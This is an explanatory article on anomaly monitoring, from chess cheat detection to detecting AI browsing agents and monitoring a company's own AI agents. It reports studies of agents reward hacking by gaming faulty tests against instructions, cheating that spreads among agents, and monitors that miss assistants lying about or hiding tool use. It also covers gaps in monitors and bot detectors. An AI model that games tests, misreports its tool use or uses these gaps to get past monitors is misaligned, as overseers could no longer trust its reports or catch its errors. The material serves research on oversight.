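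The law assumes that every change leaves some statistical trace. If a sender could produce covers with exactly the same distribution as normal ones, D would be zero, and collecting more observations would add no evidence.

### What the features leave out

A monitor is limited by the distance between the features it measures. This distance can be smaller than the distance between the behaviors themselves, because the features may leave out differences that no later analysis of them can recover. It can never be larger, because any test of the features is also a test of the full behavior and is subject to the same ceiling.

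Suppose a player has a 90% chance of matching the engine in each of two easy positions and a 20% chance in each of two hard ones. In one game he matches it in both easy positions and neither hard one, and in another he does the reverse. Regan's formula gives both games the same z-score, −0.28, because each has two matches against an expected 2.2. But by the model's probabilities, the second pattern is about 1,300 times less likely than the first.

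Turk and Polson prove the general version of this point. Shifting the good moves to different positions leaves the total, and so the z-score, unchanged. They propose adding a measure of whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions, and they test it on simulated games. The table shows how often each detector ranked a cheating game above an honest one, where 50% is chance.

| Detector | A little help on every move | Good moves shifted to hard positions |
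|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 100% | 49% |
| Timing only | 59% | 95% |
| Both | 99% | 94% |

In another of Turk and Polson's simulations, the timing detector scored only about 75% on the shifted moves. They also built the simulated cheats to leave the pattern their detector is designed to detect, so the experiment can't show that real cheats leave it. Even with this advantage, the timing detector had almost no chance over 40 games of catching someone who took five or fewer of every 40 moves from the engine. It caught 15% of cheats who took eight of every 40 moves from the engine, and 79% of those who took twelve.

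### Whether a harmful act can look normal

The theorem takes the distributions of honest and harmful behavior as given and doesn't establish how far apart they are, so its ceiling can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points. To reach the ceiling, a defender also has to know how cheats behave, but a deviation monitor starts with only a description of honest play.

In chess, engine help is useful only when it changes the player's move, so cheating has to change behavior somewhere. But the new move may still be one that honest players often make. Suppose 30% of honest players would find a winning move and a cheater always plays it. The distance for that move is 0.7, which is large. But if one player in 1,000 is cheating, a monitor that flags everyone who plays the move will accuse about 300 honest players for every cheater. The moves alone can't separate the two groups, though a record of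 window switching might.

Whether a harmful act can look completely normal depends on the act and on what the monitor records. Wagner and Soto's email-altering program makes the same system calls as an honest mail program, so a monitor of system calls can't distinguish the two, however many emails it watches. A monitor that compared each email before and after delivery could detect the tampering from a single altered email.

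## AI browsing agents on websites built to spot bots

A website that records only clicks and keystrokes can struggle to tell honest visitors from harmful ones, because both can take the same actions. AI browsing agents, which use a real browser to run errands for a person, such as comparing phones or paying a bill, have made this harder. Engineers built bot detectors on the assumption that customers are people and programs are mostly a nuisance, but an agent paying a bill is a program doing what a customer asked.

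### Customers who send software

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half the traffic to the sites it serves is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Pogorelec's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) cites a lower figure from DataDome, a bot-detection company whose customers' sites got about 26.5% of their traffic from bots and AI agents in the year to June 2026. The two companies serve different sites and may count bots differently. DataDome also found that monthly visits by AI bots to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026.

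Few of these agents identify themselves in a way a site can check. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from the vendor Arkose Labs for July to September 2026. Arkose judged 77.4% of AI agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. But 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. Meta's personal agent, Muse, looked like an ordinary Chrome browser.

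All three companies sell bot protection, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem. Still, a site that blocks every program to keep out thieves testing stolen passwords now also turns away some of its customers.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Researchers had barely measured whether a website could recognize a browsing agent before Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria published *FP-Agent* in May 2026. They built a test website and gave each visitor a separate address, so they knew which visitor had produced each click. They then sent seven agents to the site: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern.

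Each agent made 1,000 visits, split evenly among three tasks. The tasks were to book a flight by filling in a long form, to find a product and put it in a shopping cart, and to read a forum thread and write a reply. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks several times on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions.

For each visitor, the site collected 418 features of the browser and computer, such as fonts, time zone and screen size, and 50 features of behavior. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on four-fifths of the sessions and had it identify the visitor in each remaining session as a human or one of the seven agents. They scored it with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

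The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all run on the user's own computer, and on the same Mac they looked identical. The students' browsers never matched an agent's, but only because the students used different computers. A customer who runs an agent on her own laptop could easily share a browser fingerprint with it.

The score with behavior alone was 0.999. The agents differed from the students, and from one another, even in how they filled in a text box.

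| Agent | How it entered text | Average time between keys |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted it | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the whole box at once, unless told to type | Under 1 millisecond when typing |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and filled in the rest at once | 9.5 milliseconds |

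The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than the agents, and often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. The number of times they pressed the delete key was less useful for telling them apart, since the students pressed it about as often as Manus and Skyvern did. Manus pressed it before typing in a box, perhaps to clear the box. Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

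The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the item they needed, which suggests they were reading the page's code. Others moved down in short bursts, as an agent might if it had to look at each screenshot. Most agents scrolled less far and for less time than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer.

The agents differed most clearly from human users in their mouse movements. Every agent's pointer jumped to each target at the moment of the click, without moving across the page. Researchers in mouse dynamics had long used less obvious kinds of unnatural movement to catch scripts.

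### How far the near-perfect scores reach

Combining browser and behavior features gave a perfect score, but the test included only about 109 human sessions. With no errors in 109 sessions, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, a site with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag 27,000 of them. The human sessions also came from students, who are a narrow group of internet users.

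To see how much the result depended on the task, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1 with behavior only | F1 with behavior and browser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The drop in the middle column shows that much of what the classifier had learned was how each visitor behaves on a particular kind of page. The scores count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so they don't show how often the classifier mistook an agent for a person. The right-hand column probably overstates how well the method works. The local agents ran on the same few machines in every task, and the students used their own computers throughout, so the classifier could have recognized a machine from its training data.

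It also worked in a closed world, like the sendmail experiments of 1996. It had to assign every visitor to one of eight classes, so it could not report an agent that belonged to none of them.

A site that wants to intervene also has to detect agents quickly. Using behavior alone, the classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best performance, and most of the agents finished a task within that time. With browser features added, one minute was enough.

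For comparison with a widely used defense, Wang and colleagues put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot controls and turned on both settings for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from servers belonging to the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but those agents still worked.

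The comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on these seven agents on the same site. Cloudflare aims the free settings mainly at crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and Wang and colleagues didn't test its paid service. Still, the result shows that a small site relying on the free controls in early 2026 would have let in most agents without detecting them.

### A third kind of visitor

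*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich, tested bot detectors that had not been trained on AI agents. The researchers trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude used Chrome for ten tasks, including logging in, reading Wikipedia and filling in forms. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a widely used tool for automating browsers.

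A simple neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A larger network called SAINT misclassified 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, misclassified 30.0%. The fourth detector used XGBoost, the same method as FP-Agent, and misclassified none.

Choudhary and colleagues then added a third class, "agent", to the detectors and gave them examples to learn from. They trained three kinds of model ten times each, on different random samples, and none of the 30 trained models missed an agent. Their only errors were confusions between people and bots.

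They attribute the original errors to the two-class design, which has no correct answer for a visitor that is neither a person nor a traditional bot. But the two-class XGBoost detector flagged every agent. They call its success brittle because it relied on coincidences such as missing scroll events, though their three-class detectors also relied heavily on missing events. They also acknowledge that a two-class detector trained on agents labeled as bots would have flagged them. Training on examples of agents therefore probably did more to remove the errors than adding a third class, much as synthetic mouse movements had improved Acien and colleagues' detector. The third class is still useful because it lets a site send agents to a page designed for them instead of blocking them or treating them as people.

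Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector with only two features caught every agent and never labeled a person or a bot as an agent. The features were how often the pointer produced movement events and how much the length of clicks varied. The researchers had expected agents to be recognizable by their rhythm, with a pause while the language model runs and then a burst of actions, and had designed four features to capture it. When they removed features one at a time, all four turned out to be unnecessary.

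A detector that used a third feature alone labeled every visitor an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but only one in three of its alarms was correct.

The two useful features are traces of automation. A person using a mouse produces a dense stream of small events and holds each click for a slightly different time, while Playwright creates only the events its commands call for. Choudhary and colleagues tested whether more humanlike movement would hide these traces. In the hardest test, the software replayed cursor movements recorded from real people. The detector still caught all 524 sessions, because the recordings changed the pointer's path but not how Playwright delivered events to the page.

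That is strong evidence about one tool and one AI model. Choudhary and colleagues expect other tools that control Chrome through the same built-in channel to leave similar traces, though they haven't tested this. They expect the detector to miss agents that bypass browser automation tools altogether. The human data is also limited, because it came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse and included nobody like a person reading a long article, who may barely touch the mouse. Detection of agents stayed perfect after the features tied to typing and scrolling were removed, but that test can't show how the detector would classify such readers.

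Choudhary and colleagues simulated their 5,000 bots by drawing each feature from a bell curve with an assumed average and spread. They argue that this doesn't affect the 30% to 39% error, because the people and agents were real. But the detectors learned to recognize bots from the simulated ones, so different simulated bots could have shifted the detectors' decision boundary and changed those percentages.

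### Recognizing the tool instead of the decision

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), a stress test published in November, extends this research to software that has learned to generate mouse and keyboard input.

FP-Agent and the Munich study show that websites can often recognize the software that presses the keys, but they provide much less evidence that websites can recognize an AI's choices. Skyvern is the clearest example. Its public source code sets a 10-millisecond gap between keys, and FP-Agent measured 9.5, so the "typing style" that the classifier learned was a number a programmer had chosen. Browser Use's code sets an 18-millisecond gap, but the browser processed the key presses in bunches and the site recorded about 5. In both cases, a software update could change the timing without changing the agent's decisions.

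Two AI models that use the same tool could also leave the same trace, and switching tools could change a model's trace. A site that blocks a trace therefore blocks a way of operating a browser, regardless of who uses it or why.

The time between actions reflects the agent's decisions more directly, since a model needs time to choose its next step. The Munich detectors didn't need timing, but they had plenty of automation traces to use instead. Timing may be more useful where those traces are missing, though a slow connection or a faster model would also change the delays.

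None of this shows whether a visit is harmful. Arkose found that 96.8% of sessions by Instinct, another personal agent, looked medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques Arkose associates with criminals. Yet Arkose linked no sessions by Instinct or Muse to an attack. Mitchell Davies, who leads research in Arkose's threat intelligence team, told Lagonsin that every agent the company tracks shows signs of automation, and that the real question is what the agent came to do.

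The same limit applies to a company that monitors its own AI agents. The company already knows that the user is software, so it has to look for signs of a bad decision.

### The browsers that updated too quickly

A monitor can also find agents by watching many visitors at once. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a large telephone company's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000.

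The visitors presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. As customers do, they signed in, completed the extra security step that many accounts require, looked at bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and put new ones in shopping carts.

When a new version of the browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, since each person's computer updates on its own schedule. In the new stream of traffic, the share using the new version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in around 48 hours. Cequence concluded that a single operator was running these browsers in the cloud and had updated them together.

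This is group detection, like comparing the timelines of Twitter accounts. A single browser that updates on the first day is unremarkable, and only the speed of the group as a whole was abnormal. More humanlike clicking would not have removed this pattern, because it came from how somebody maintained the machines.

The method has narrow uses. The site has to wait for an update, and Cequence must already have had some way to separate this traffic from the rest in order to measure how quickly it updates. An agent that runs in a customer's own browser would update whenever that customer did. The account comes from the vendor and includes no data that an outsider could check.

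The phone company's response matters as much as the detection. It let the traffic continue under monitoring after Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious. The agents were posing as people, but they appeared to be carrying out tasks for customers.

In October, Cequence saw attackers use the name of a popular AI agent as cover while they tried stolen usernames and passwords on an online marketplace, a practice called credential stuffing. They made 414,210 visits in a week, all to the sign-in page, and every one ended in an error. The total was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

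Spotting these attackers didn't require a baseline of human behavior. Genuine agents mostly read pages and compare products, which accounted for 85% of the 281,627 visits in a separate Cequence sample, and no customer's assistant has a reason to fail to sign in hundreds of thousands of times. But the evidence was so clear only because the attackers needed to make many attempts, whereas a thief with one correct password would have signed in on the first.

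### Signed requests

The marketplace could have dismissed the impostor sooner if the real agent had carried proof of its identity. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for such proof. Cloudflare put it forward in May 2025, and in September 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

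1. The company behind an agent creates two matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. For each request to a website, the agent uses the private key to produce a signature. The signature covers at least the website's name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. A signature made with any other key fails.

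Anyone can copy an agent's name, but producing its signature requires the private key. The website doesn't need a prior agreement with the company or a measure of how human the visitor looks. It can also recognize the same agent on later visits, even if the company replaces its keys, because the address stays the same.

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. If a thief gave a stolen password to a properly signed agent, the signature would still be valid. A smaller gap is that the minimum signature covers the site but not the particular page or action, so someone who intercepted a request might be able to reuse its signature on that site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures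 expire within 24 hours.

Signing is also voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that didn't use the system at the time of their study. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognize them. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another.

If Meta's Muse agent signed every request, a site could reject any unsigned visitor that claimed to be Muse. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura, DataDome's head of threat research, saw Meta begin signing some of Muse's requests around October 12. Relatively few were signed by the end of the month, so an unsigned request could still be genuine. Segura concluded that sites still needed to examine the visitor's browser for other clues.

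Even with full adoption, the site could identify the company behind an agent but not the user it was acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the agent as an intermediary that hides the user from the server. If one of a million people who share an agent abuses a site, blocking the agent also blocks the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy, a scrambled code known as a hashed user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The site still has to judge from that user's behavior whether to act.

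### Recognizing a bot without reacting

Operators who refuse to sign can keep adjusting their bots until they get in. If a site blocks a bot as soon as it recognizes it, the operator learns that the latest change failed. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* describes how Cloudflare tries to withhold this information. Its new detection system can recognize a bot from some trait "without visibly reacting to it", so the operator has no reason to remove that trait.

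Cloudflare also plans to use short-lived rules, each aimed at one attack, and to introduce and retire them at random intervals. Anything an operator learned about one rule would soon be out of date. The initial launch included only the continuous retraining of Cloudflare's detection model on new traffic.

Cequence (2026) described a case in June that suggests why this might work. Bot operators discussed in public why a site kept catching them, and at one point they released 16 code changes in 48 hours. None of their changes affected the behavior that Cequence's detector relied on. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and operators who guessed what the detector relied on would have been less likely to feature in it.

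Withholding feedback protects a detector from being studied, but it doesn't help the detector find bots it doesn't already recognize. It also depends on secrecy, as reCAPTCHA's hidden risk score does, because a leak could reveal the sign Cloudflare had been hiding.

A site can't hide forever that it has recognized a bot. Letting the bot copy a few more prices does little harm, but if it is about to empty a bank account, the site has to stop it, and the bot's operator then learns that it was detected. Pope accepts that determined attackers will get through, and describes the aim as making attacks cost more than they earn. Motoyama and colleagues made the same argument for CAPTCHAs, and in both cases it is weak against a thief who needs to succeed only once. Pope gives no figures for how much the new system raises an attacker's costs.

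Mistakes are harder to correct when a site classes a customer as a bot without showing it, because the customer may never find out. A customer who fails a CAPTCHA at least knows something is wrong. Cloudflare runs each new version of its model on live traffic without affecting visitors, and holds the version back if it would score real people worse. It also plans to learn from errors that websites report, though this will help only with errors that somebody notices.

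## Setting a baseline for an AI agent

A company that monitors its own AI agents has to tell proper conduct from improper conduct, not software from people. A deviation monitor can help only if the company has a record of proper conduct to compare the agents' behavior against. Several records could serve as this baseline, and they can conflict.

### Four meanings of normal

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why its nightly software tests fail. The agent reads the test code, runs a few tests, then opens a credentials file that holds the password to the customer database. It may be checking whether the tests can connect to the database, or it may be about to copy the password somewhere it doesn't belong. The records in this table are made up.

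| Baseline | What the company finds | Opening the file looks |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | Engineers open the file in 20% of similar jobs | Normal |
| The agent's own past | The agent opened it in 3 of its last 1,000 jobs | Abnormal |
| Other agents | 38 of 40 copies given this job opened it | Normal |
| The task's instructions | They don't mention the database | Unclear |

Human work is a natural standard for what a company finds acceptable, but agents differ from people in ways that don't matter. An agent that reads 300 files in ten minutes would set off any alarm based on how fast engineers read. The monitor would have to ignore pace and use only features that should be the same for people and agents, such as which files a job requires.

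Comparing the agent with its own past avoids that problem, because the software and tools are the same. But a coding agent's work varies far more than sendmail's did, so three jobs in 1,000 may mean only that few earlier jobs involved the database.

Comparing the agent with others on the same job removes much of this variation. Group detection on Twitter identified bots by their similarity to each other, whereas the company would look for an agent that behaves differently from the rest. But copies of one model share the same training and may all have the same bad habit, so 38 copies opening the file is weaker evidence that the job called for it than 38 engineers opening it independently.

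Only the task's instructions are directly relevant to why the agent opened the file. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check that runs before each tool call and searches the agent's context (everything it has been told or shown) for evidence that justifies the call. The check distinguishes between errors in choosing the tool, setting its parameters and interpreting the request. Opening the credentials file would probably raise a question about parameters, because a coding agent has to read files and only this file's name is unusual.

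This kind of check resembles Provos's list of permitted system calls, except that every job needs a new list. The instruction "Find out why the tests fail" neither permits nor forbids opening the file. Opening it would make sense if a test had just failed because the database refused its password, so the monitor has to follow the whole run. Usually this means asking another language model to judge the action, and its judgment can be wrong. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which tests similar checks on computer-using agents, reports a lower detection rate for actions that are merely irrelevant to the task than for other kinds of misaligned action.

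### Three detectors and their scores

Researchers usually grade detectors of bad agent runs with F1, the score that Wang and colleagues used for browsing agents. It is a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × detection rate × share correct ÷ (detection rate + share correct)

A detector that catches 57% of bad runs and is right in 86% of its alarms scores 0.69, the harmonic mean of the two rates. This mean is always closer to the lower number than to the higher one, so a detector that misses most bad runs can't make up for it by being right about the few it flags.

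Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a baseline from the order in which an agent calls its tools. A company can log these calls without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, asks for a recommendation, then fetches a checklist from one or more of 18 departments. TraceAegis works in four steps:

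1. It arranges the tools in levels, according to the order in which harmless runs used them. The departments share a level because their order doesn't matter.
2. It splits each run into short units that pass through the levels once. A visit to two departments becomes two units.
3. A language model summarizes the conditions that go with each unit, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopedics.
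4. A new run raises an alarm if it contains a unit that the baseline lacks, or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions.

The baseline of short units resembles the New Mexico group's windows of system calls, but adds a check on meaning. The researchers produced 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that handles purchasing requests. F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 in the clinic and from 0.74 to 0.94 in purchasing, depending on which of five language models did the summarizing and checking. The same models scored 0.51 to 0.87 when they judged the runs without TraceAegis. Without the step that splits runs into units, one model's F1 in the clinic fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

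These scores come from tests in which about half the runs were abnormal. The best version in the clinic caught 96% of the abnormal runs, and its published results imply that it flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones. At those rates, if only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, 10,000 runs would produce about 10 correct alarms and 330 false ones.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The company's red team tampered with material the agent used, for example to make it write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 manipulated runs, but the researchers gave no false alarm rate for this test. All three agents follow a set workflow. A clinic agent that starts searching for sensitive files is doing something no harmless run did, but reading files is most of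 a coding agent's work.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tested the simplest form of deviation monitoring, which treats bad runs as outliers. A language model converted each step of a run into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Advani then averaged the lists for each run and applied three standard outlier detectors, which had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. The test had 1,000 good runs and 836 bad ones, so flagging every run would have scored 0.63. Averaging was the main problem, because in a ten-step run with one bad step, nine-tenths of the average comes from ordinary steps.

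Advani then trained a model to match tasks with suitable runs, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The final version also processes the steps in order and reconstructs them, since a badly ordered run should be harder to reconstruct. It scored 0.88 on one set of runs and 0.94 on the other. Performance fell as runs got longer, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for 11 or more, which is discouraging for monitoring agents that work for hours.

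Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model on labeled examples of normal and abnormal runs, rather than on normal runs alone. The examples came from a collection of 63,484 runs, half of them with an error the researchers had inserted. The trained model averaged an F1 of 0.82 across normal and abnormal runs, compared with 0.70 for the same model without the training. It correctly identified the step where the error began and roughly described the error in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for the untrained models. When the researchers excluded all runs in simulated physical environments from the training data and then tested on those runs, detection hardly declined, but success at finding the step dropped from 53% to 38%. An analyst needs to know the step as well as whether the run is abnormal, because otherwise an alarm about a run of several hundred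 steps takes a lot of work to check.

### Where the bad runs came from

None of the three detectors faced an agent that was trying to look normal. Liu, Ruan and colleagues gave their agents improper tasks, tampered with the replies from their tools or scrambled the link between symptoms and departments, so that back pain led to psychiatry. For TrajAD, a language model continued each run after a fault was inserted. The faults were mistakes, needless repetition and failure to stop when a task was finished or impossible. These are worth catching, but they don't involve an agent hiding its behavior.

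Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. For example, it added a search for new apps to a set of errands for a phone company's customer. An agent trying to get the database password would have no reason to add a step so obviously unrelated to its job. Advani acknowledged that relying on anomalies written by a language model risked circularity, and added two outside collections, one of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and one of 184 failures by groups of agents. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the first and 92% of the second, but neither collection included normal runs, so the results don't measure how often it would raise false alarms.

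Acien and colleagues could at least train their mouse-movement detector on imitations of people. For agents, researchers have barely begun to collect such imitations.

### New tasks and new models

A baseline describes the work an agent has done so far, but the agent's work changes over time. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how such changes affect a monitor of chatbot conversations. They trained a safety classifier on examples of safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out seven kinds of misconduct, and then tested it on those seven. They also added two measures of unfamiliarity: how unlikely the words are according to a language model trained on safe conversations, and how far the classifier's internal activity is from its usual pattern.

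With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar, harmless conversations, the classifier alone caught an average of 39% of the new misconduct. Adding both measures raised this to 46%, but one of them also caused false alarms. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them. With the measure of internal activity added, it flagged 98%, only because Swahili was new to the monitor.

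Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the baseline cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the detection of misconduct. A company can fix this kind of failure with a few examples once somebody has confirmed that the new material is harmless. The results on tool use are more worrying for anyone monitoring agents, because no method caught even 20% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about a tool's results or concealed that it had used one.

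A baseline is harder to adjust for a new model version than for a new language, because a new version changes every copy of the agent at once. Records from before the update then describe, in effect, a different agent. If a company paused its monitor after each model update, as Microsoft pauses its sign-in check for new accounts, it would be without the monitor when it knew least about the model.

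### Misconduct that becomes normal

Updating a baseline can also make misconduct part of it. If the coding agent has opened the credentials file without need on every job since its first day, doing so again won't look unusual compared with its own record. TraceAegis requires that new runs can add relationships between tools to the baseline but never remove any. That suits a baseline of runs that somebody has checked, but a bad sequence added by mistake will stay.

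*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly misconduct can become common enough to seem normal. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special-case code for the test's inputs. Agents that couldn't finish honestly were supposed to stop and explain why.

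The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each session once for every round in which it submitted work. About four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. A program flagged suspicious code in most experiments, and language models confirmed the cheating without being told which condition an agent had been in.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A company that used those first-round runs as its baseline would have treated cheating in a third of runs as normal.

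When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, because the record still showed them code that passed the test.

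Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' code from the previous round, but the code was not labeled as accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Over all 12 networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents that had a cheat for a neighbor and 2% among those that didn't.

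Contact with a cheat doesn't explain all of this. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Cheating also didn't always spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks, and Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would copy one another's use of a password.

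The habit could carry over to a new task. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so restarting agents between jobs may remove most of the effect.

Misconduct that spreads between agents is about the worst case for a monitor that compares agents with their peers, because in a team where 94% cheat, the honest agents are the outliers. Searching for copied text wouldn't help much either, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code. A baseline recorded while agents worked alone would reveal the jump from 7% to 94%, if nobody had updated it since. But a company that never updates its baseline runs into the Swahili problem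 and gets alarms for every new kind of work.

The task's instructions avoid this dilemma as a baseline because they explicitly forbade the cheat throughout, however many agents ignored them. To set a similar baseline, the company with the nightly tests would first have to decide when an agent may open the credentials file.

The timing of an alarm also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already listed it as accepted. An alarm that reaches an analyst a day later may identify the first offender long after the others have started cheating too.

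### Looking for abnormal reasons

An agent takes the same action whether it opens the credentials file to repair a connection or to steal the password. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to look for the difference in the model's internal activity. Researchers can record the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network's layers compute while turning an input into an output.

Paul Christiano proposed the approach in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagined an AI model that predicts what the security cameras around a diamond will show. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might sometimes predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano wanted to explain how the model arrives at its prediction in the usual cases, then check whether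 that explanation holds in each new case. This monitor would look for unusual processing even when the input and output seem normal, whereas an ordinary deviation monitor looks for unusual inputs or actions.

Christiano hoped the method could also catch a model that behaved well in training only to serve some other aim, and later acted on that aim. If different processes drive the model's behavior before and after this change, the method might detect the change the first time it happens. The method needs a precise definition of "explanation", which Christiano said he didn't yet have, and he thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. The Alignment Research Center is still working on the theory.

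Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried simpler, statistical versions at EleutherAI, an AI research group. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. The table shows how often detectors ranked a Bob-like case as more abnormal than an Alice-like one, where 50% is chance. "Best" is the highest score of any detector at any layer.

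| Task | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

The method worked well on arithmetic, but on other tasks it sometimes did no better than chance. The best scores also overstate what a company could expect, because it wouldn't know in advance which detector and layer to choose. Llama did worse partly because it failed to learn some of the quirks, so there was nothing to detect, but it did learn the two non-arithmetic quirks in the table. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, and that the method might suit low-stakes uses.

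They also found that an earlier success came partly from a shortcut. Every normal prompt had contained the name Alice, so a detector could work by checking whether the name was missing, much as checking for the word "earthquake" had made a Twitter benchmark look easy. Using more names lowered the scores on most tasks. Trying more detectors didn't help much, because most of those that read activations made nearly the same distinctions.

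*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that doesn't rely on activations. The method starts with trusted examples that the model handles normally. It then makes many small random changes to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and tracks how each change affects the model's error on the trusted examples and on a new case. If the errors rise and fall together, the new output probably depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. Otherwise, the method treats the case as abnormal.

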